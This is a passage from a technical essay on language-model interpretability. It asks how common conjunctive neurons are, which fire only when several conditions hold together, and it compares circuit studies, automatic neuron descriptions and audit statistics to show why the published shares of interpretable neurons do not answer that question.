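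At least four of the seven rows imply more than one condition, so conjunctive neurons may be fairly common among the neurons that matter for agreement. But the descriptions rely on the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, and the ablations don't test whether each condition is necessary. The attribution scores can't test this either, because "The parents" and "The parent" differ in number but are both in English. A neuron for plurals in English and a neuron for plurals in any language could get the same score.

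### Cities, sums and opposites

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", and scaled each group's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the activations of any group except "state" could change the model's top answer.

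Intervening on a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. The neuron's automatic description is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', which sounds like a conjunction of a word and a topic. But the only "is" in the example question comes before the word "capital", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The neuron presumably fires at "Answer:", so it probably doesn't need the word "is". "The next word is a state capital" may describe it better, and that is arguably one condition. The intervention shows how the neuron affects the output, but not how many conditions must hold for it to fire.

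A similar problem arises in other groups. In the "capital" group, one neuron is specific to English and another is multilingual. The English one seems to require both a concept and a language, but a neuron that just detects the English word "capital" would behave the same way.

Addition gives clearer examples. Arora and colleagues had the model add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depends on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each digit, with an AUC above 0.9 (or below 0.1, for neurons that contribute less when the sum ends in that digit). One neuron in layer 21 distinguishes sums ending in 1 with an AUC of 0.999. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers such as 3 or 7, which should not matter for decimal addition. Those AUCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

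The last digit of a sum depends on both numbers. A neuron for sums ending in 1 must respond to ten combinations of last digits, such as 0 and 1 or 4 and 7. It is an OR of ten ANDs if the features are the digits of the two numbers, but it detects a single feature if "the sum ends in 1" counts as a feature. Many of these neurons are in late layers, so some may only use a sum that earlier neurons computed. The evidence is also about attribution, which can be zero because the neuron is inactive or because its output makes no difference on that problem.

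In another task, Arora and colleagues asked a model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons that track the language and tens that track the word or its type, such as temperature. But their search would miss a neuron that matters only for one word in one language, because each combination appears in only one of the 54 prompts. A neuron that matters only for "hot" in German would have an AUC of 0.58 as a German neuron and 0.56 as a "hot" neuron, far below their threshold of 0.9. The single-feature tests for universal neurons have the same weakness.

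### Why interventions give no share

These studies start with a behaviour and identify the neurons that contribute to it, so they don't sample neurons evenly. Studying how a model answers a question about Dallas and state capitals will reveal neurons that respond to combinations, while studying a different question might reveal mostly context neurons. The share of conjunctive neurons in a circuit can therefore be higher or lower than in the whole model.

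Ablating every neuron and measuring the average loss would cover the whole model, but it would favour neurons that fire often. Suppose a conjunctive neuron fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens, and removing it raises the loss by 1 on each of them, so the average loss rises by 0.00001. Removing a context neuron that fires on 10% of tokens, and raising the loss by 0.01 on each, has an average effect 100 times as large. Redundancy makes the problem worse, because removing one of two similar detectors may have little effect even when the phrase they detect is present.

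Counting conjunctive or conditionally firing neurons would require measuring each neuron's own activation, not only the model's output. One could sample neurons at random, find text that activates each one, and remove the signals for its suspected conditions one at a time. Google DeepMind's athlete study came close to a count for one type of conjunction by calculating the interaction between first and last names for every neuron in five layers. But the post reports only the weighted sum for each athlete. Each neuron's results for the four combinations of first and last names could be used to count how many of the 51,200 neurons in those layers need a full name to fire.

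## Describing neurons by hand and with language models

Circuit studies choose neurons for their role in one behaviour. To get a fairer sample, researchers can take random neurons, or every neuron in a model, and have a person or a language model describe what makes each one fire. They then grade the descriptions to find the share of neurons with a good description or a single main meaning. Published shares run from 1.7% to about 90%. These shares don't measure how common conjunctive neurons are, because a neuron with a single meaning can still need several conditions at once to fire.

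### From hand ratings to automatic descriptions

Researchers have treated feed-forward neurons as detectors of patterns in text for some years. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces this view to a 2021 study by Geva and colleagues, in which neurons also promote particular words in the output. A pattern can be a single word or a combination of words, so calling a neuron a pattern detector does not establish whether it is conjunctive.

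In 2022, Anthropic researchers measured how often a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron. People could do this for 35% of neurons in ordinary models and 60% in models with SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons from firing at once. The researchers warned that SoLU might make some other features harder to find. An incomplete hypothesis can easily pass this test. For example, someone who sees twenty passages about social security that activate a neuron will quickly form a clear hypothesis, whether or not the neuron also fires on "security" alone.

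Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which means that the rater could not form any hypothesis about at least half of the rated neurons.

Rating neurons by hand is slow, so Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's most capable language model, to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Automatic description of this kind has three steps:

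1. An explainer model sees passages of text with the neuron's activations and writes a short description.
2. A second model, or the same one, uses only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text.
3. A score measures how well the predicted activations match the real ones.

GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. Both critics and supporters of neuron-level interpretability have quoted that percentage ever since.

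A neuron can have a clear meaning and still score low. In the earlier "social security" example, a description that mentions only "security" captures 20% of the variance, so the neuron would fail this test. Some of the other 98.3% of neurons could therefore be conjunctive neurons whose descriptions left out a condition, though the scores alone can't show how many.

Automatic descriptions have since become cheap. One project described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 4.6 cents each, or roughly $21,000 in total. At that price, the main obstacle to counting conjunctive neurons is now deciding what a description must get right, rather than the number of neurons.

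### One main job

Cammarata returned to the question in October 2026 with better tools and newer models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Dense models and models with routed experts looked roughly similar, as did models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

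The essay acknowledges that these percentages depend on several choices, including how weak an activation to consider and what to count as one thing. A lower activation threshold usually adds more related things to a neuron's job, and closely related idioms in two languages could be counted together or separately. Cammarata examined smaller sets more closely, considering only strong activations, and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker condition than having one main job, because a neuron with two related jobs also meets it.

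The rise from 1.7% to 90% is therefore not a measure of how much clearer neurons have become, or even of how much the tools have improved:

| Model | What the study counted | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, 2022 | Neurons | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% |
| SoLU models, 2022 | Neurons | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 60% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All neurons | GPT-4's description captures over half of the variance | 1.7% |
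| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

Only the third and fourth rows concern the same model, and they use different tests. A simple calculation shows how large an effect the test can have. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 whenever a text mentions the *Titanic*, which happens on 1 token in 10,000. On all other tokens, its output fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of s. The best possible description of its main job, "the *Titanic*", captures

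share of variance = 0.01 / (0.01 + s²)

because the *Titanic* tokens contribute about 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01 to the variance.

| Standard deviation of the weak activations (s) | Variance captured |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20% |

With s = 0.2, the weak activations are typically only 2% as strong as the response to the *Titanic*. The neuron would easily pass an audit that looks for one main function, but it fails a test that requires the description to explain half of the variance. The choice of test passages matters just as much. If the *Titanic* tokens made up 1% of the test text instead of 0.01%, the same description would explain 96% of the variance.

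This problem especially affects conjunctive neurons because they tend to fire rarely. A variance score over ordinary text penalises them for weak activations that may have little effect on the model. An audit of strong activations gives them a perfect score even if the description omits half of their conditions.

### Objections to the 90% estimate

Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture of interpretability.

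One such disagreement concerns the essay's best-known example, a neuron in the 2014 image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now thinks the common feature is a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision to the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

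"V shape" is a shorter description than "cat OR car", and it correctly predicts the neuron's response to the pool table. It would still be incomplete if the neuron fired more strongly for a V-shaped cat than for an equally sharp V on a plain background. The neuron would then be conditional, because its response to the shape would depend partly on the object. Testing this would require pictures that vary the shape and the object separately.

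Nanda also doubts that partial explanations of neurons can add up to a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but it matters for counting conjunctions because, if later layers respond to the pair, the model uses a conjunction even though each neuron needs only one condition. An accurate description of every neuron in one layer could therefore miss combinations that appear only in how the next layer uses those neurons' outputs.

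### When the main job is a conjunction

Having one meaning and needing one condition are separate properties, so a neuron can have either without the other:

| | Needs one condition | Needs several conditions together |
|---|---|---|
| One main job | A neuron for French text | A neuron for "social security" only |
| Several unrelated jobs | A neuron for French text and for the word "weather" | The Pythia neuron for "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases |

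The 90% estimate is for the first row. It doesn't show how the neuron poles in that row divide between the two columns, so it is compatible with almost any share of conjunctive neurons.

Some of the essay's own descriptions sound like conjunctions. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. This seems to require a cheap purchase, a favourable comparison and a feeling of vindication. One could test it by removing each condition in turn:

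| Text | Missing condition |
|---|---|
| A shopper gloats that a £10 kettle has outlasted a friend's £100 one | None |
| A product test finds, without comment, that the £10 kettle lasts longer | Vindication |
| A shopper admits that the £10 kettle broke first | Favourable comparison |
| A shopper gloats that the £100 kettle was worth the money | Cheap purchase |

If the neuron fires strongly only for the first text, it requires all three conditions. If it also fires for the second, it responds to good bargains whatever the tone. A neuron for gloating about purchases in general would fire for the first and the last. All three kinds of neuron would have similar top examples if their strongest activations happened to come from enthusiastic product reviews.

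Cammarata writes that neurons tracking a feeling or social cue like this are among the most common the project has found. Many of these presumably depend on both an attitude and a situation, which is a good reason to expect conjunctive neurons to be common in large models. But Cammarata gives no count, and nobody has published the near misses that would show how many of the conditions in these descriptions are necessary.

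A neuron's offshoots can have different numbers of conditions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization. The result is an OR of related things, at least one of which may be an AND. If the neuron fires at "yourself" in "do it yourself" but not in "ask yourself", that offshoot depends on the earlier words. An audit would record the neuron as having one main function with small offshoots, and so wouldn't count the conjunction.

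Weak activations also matter for the four-cell test. A neuron usually responds less to A alone or B alone than to both, so these two cells often fall in the part of the activation range that audits leave out. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to voyages and steam engines. It may combine several signs of an early ocean liner and respond a little to each, which would make it a soft version of an AND, or it may have come to respond to the *Titanic* first during training and to related subjects later.

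A neuron can also appear to have a second meaning because its description is wrong. Cammarata found that many of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool's description left this out because the tool used only earlier text as context. An automatic count of conditions could similarly record "*Titanic* OR some unrelated phrase" for a neuron that responds when the next word is likely to concern ships.

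### Narrower neurons in larger models

Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. The essay's clearest evidence comes from retraining improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. One neuron covers many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons cover specific kinds in the large ones. This is more direct evidence of splitting than the probe scores from Pythia, although InceptionV1 is not a transformer.

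Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier evidence that neurons in larger language models are harder to explain well in words, which seems to suggest the opposite, but both could be right. If a neuron for capital letters splits into narrower ones, such as one for constants in Python code, a person may recognise each of them immediately. But "capital letters" is no longer an adequate description, so an explainer that leaves out "in Python code" will score worse than before. Falling scores would then be a sign of more conjunctive neurons, though they could equally come from weaker descriptions or more polysemantic neurons.

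### Using descriptions to predict firing

In the essay's companion paper, Tigges and colleagues ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated neurons. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes, each of which is one way the neuron functions in the network. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for an overwhelming share of their causal effect. The rest had a small number of modes, and some were genuinely polysemantic.

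A mode is closer to a branch of an OR than to a condition in an AND. Suppose one neuron fires for "social security" and another fires for either "prime factors" or "living room". The first has one mode and the second has two, and each mode has two conditions. Counting modes distinguishes these two neurons, but it doesn't distinguish the first from a neuron that fires for every "security", which also has one mode. The circuits may help determine whether a mode has several conditions, because they include the earlier neurons that drive it. Switching off those earlier neurons one at a time would show whether the later neuron needs signals from all of them or only some.

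Tigges and colleagues also had research agents write descriptions, and gave them to a judge model. The judge could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text. This is much better evidence than a description that merely sounds plausible. But random text is a lenient comparison for a conjunction. Suppose a neuron fires only on "social security", and its description mentions only "security". The judge sees 100 passages that activate the neuron and 100 that don't:

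| Passages that don't activate the neuron | Correct on activating passages | Correct on the others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text, of which 2 contain "security" | 100 | 98 | 99% |
| Text with "security" after another word | 100 | 0 | 50% |

The incomplete description is almost perfectly accurate on random text but no better than guessing on near misses. Descriptions can therefore have high accuracy against random text even if they miss a condition in a large share of conjunctive neurons.

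In a second test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token where the neuron fires strongly. Ablating the neuron raises the transformer's loss, and using the simulated activations instead recovered 73% of the most that such a replacement could recover of that increase. Unlike simple detection, this test requires the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires. However, omitting a condition from the description does most of its harm on tokens where the simulated neuron fires but the real one is nearly silent, and a test restricted to strong firing gives those tokens little weight.

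The agents were also able to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions include enough to activate the neurons, but not that everything in them is necessary. If an agent thinks the bargain neuron needs a kettle, it will write about kettles, and the neuron will fire whether or not kettles matter. The agents could instead write near misses that leave out one condition at a time, which would come close to an automated four-cell test. This would also cover pairs like "et cetera" that ordinary text can't test.

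### How much firing the descriptions cover

Tigges and colleagues focus on strong activations because weak ones seem to matter little. In each layer's chosen experts, they kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. They attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Percentiles can be misleading for conjunctive neurons. If a neuron fires on 0.01% of tokens, the top 3% contains 300 times as many tokens as the neuron fires on. In a random sample from that range, the neuron would barely activate on almost any token, so it would look incoherent. Cammarata prefers to use fractions of each neuron's strongest activation. For a neuron with a peak of 10, any activation above 5 would then count as strong, however rare it is.

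In a reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result holds in other models. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

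| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the average share of neurons kept on a token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. These are also the shares of tokens on which the average neuron is kept, so the drop fits the idea that neurons become more selective as models grow.

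A large share of neurons could be rare conjunctive ones even though the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens, far more than such a neuron would need. For example, if the model kept 20% of its neurons on every token and each of the others on 2% of tokens, the average would be 21.6%, but four fifths of the neurons would be quite selective. A histogram of how often each neuron is kept would be more informative than the average.

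The reply also found that neurons in experts look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. If the router supplies one of a neuron's conditions, a description based only on the tokens routed to its expert will omit that condition, as in the earlier example of closing brackets in LaTeX.

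It is unclear how far this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its choice of expert depends much less on the current token. Including the expert that processes every token weakens the sparsity result. Under the original rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share it needs to 12%. None of these measurements tests whether neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to examine in a separate labelling study.

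### Describing what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap avoided part of the dispute by asking what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, then tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

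The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it can't be subtracted from 100% to give a share of monosemantic neurons. It also concerns only one side of the neuron. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking program and the Gospel writer has one meaning by its output, but there are at least two routes to it. Each route could need more than one condition. If the neuron stays silent when a text about password cracking has no reason to mention a name, then it requires both the topic and an expected name:

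(password cracking AND a name expected) OR (the fourth Gospel AND a name expected)

An audit that only counts meanings, whether by input or by output, would miss these ANDs. The automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron is also gated, and while the gate is open its activations are all negative, so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its output vector.

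Their findings on facts are more relevant to conjunctions. It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. We would expect this if the model adds up signals from many fairly general neurons, like the colour and shape neurons in the compositional code. It also makes it unlikely that each fact has a single dedicated neuron. But the related concepts could themselves be conjunctions. For example, "authors of the Gospels" is more general than the author of one Gospel, but it still combines a profession with a set of books.

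Shone and Dunlap also used individual neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. A neuron that only detected certain words should do about as well as a keyword search with the right words, so the advantage suggests that many of these neurons take context into account. They could be responding to a broad topic, which is one condition, or to particular words in a harmful context, which is two. Because Shone and Dunlap selected these neurons for the task, the results are weak evidence about neurons in general.

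### Splitting a neuron into parts

Other researchers assume that a neuron has several meanings and try to separate them. In *NeuronScope* (2026), language-model agents break a neuron's behaviour into components, each a single condition that a test could disprove. A clustering step then merges components with similar meanings. One example neuron splits into contextual causation and the use of prepositions. For layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method without its final refinement gives an average of 5.05 meanings per neuron.

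Five meanings per neuron and one main job per neuron pole may be compatible results, because the methods differ in what they merge. Cammarata groups "diy" and "do it yourself" into one job because the second grew out of the first, while a method that looks for separate conditions could list both. A small offshoot also counts as much as the main job in a list of components, even if it accounts for a tiny fraction of the neuron's effect.

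For counting conjunctions, single-condition components create a further problem. A list of conditions doesn't show whether a neuron needs all of them or any one of them:

| Neuron | Components | "social security" | "airport security" | "social studies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | "social"; "security" | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Polysemantic | "social"; "security" | Fires | Fires | Fires |

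The method could assign both neurons the same two components, even though the neurons behave differently. If it then treats the components as separate meanings, the conjunctive neuron will look polysemantic, so part of the average of five could come from conditions that work together. The clustering could also make the opposite error and merge two alternatives into one meaning because they are similar.

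A safer method would separate a neuron's alternatives first and then look for conditions. Shabalin and Piotrowski point to several studies in which a neuron's strong activations fall into coherent clusters that a standard clustering method can find. They suspect that a small set of other neurons firing at the same time identifies each cluster. For the Pythia neuron with many phrases, one cluster might contain "prime factors" and another "International Coven". A researcher could then run the four-cell test inside the first cluster, with near misses such as "prime numbers" and "risk factors", without the second cluster confusing the result.

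Even then, the share of conjunctive neurons would depend on how many of a neuron's clusters must be conjunctive for the neuron to count. Suppose each neuron has five clusters, and each cluster independently has a 20% chance of being conjunctive, meaning it needs two or more conditions. About 67% of neurons would then have at least one conjunctive cluster, and about 0.03% would have five. If every neuron had a single cluster, both figures would be 20%.
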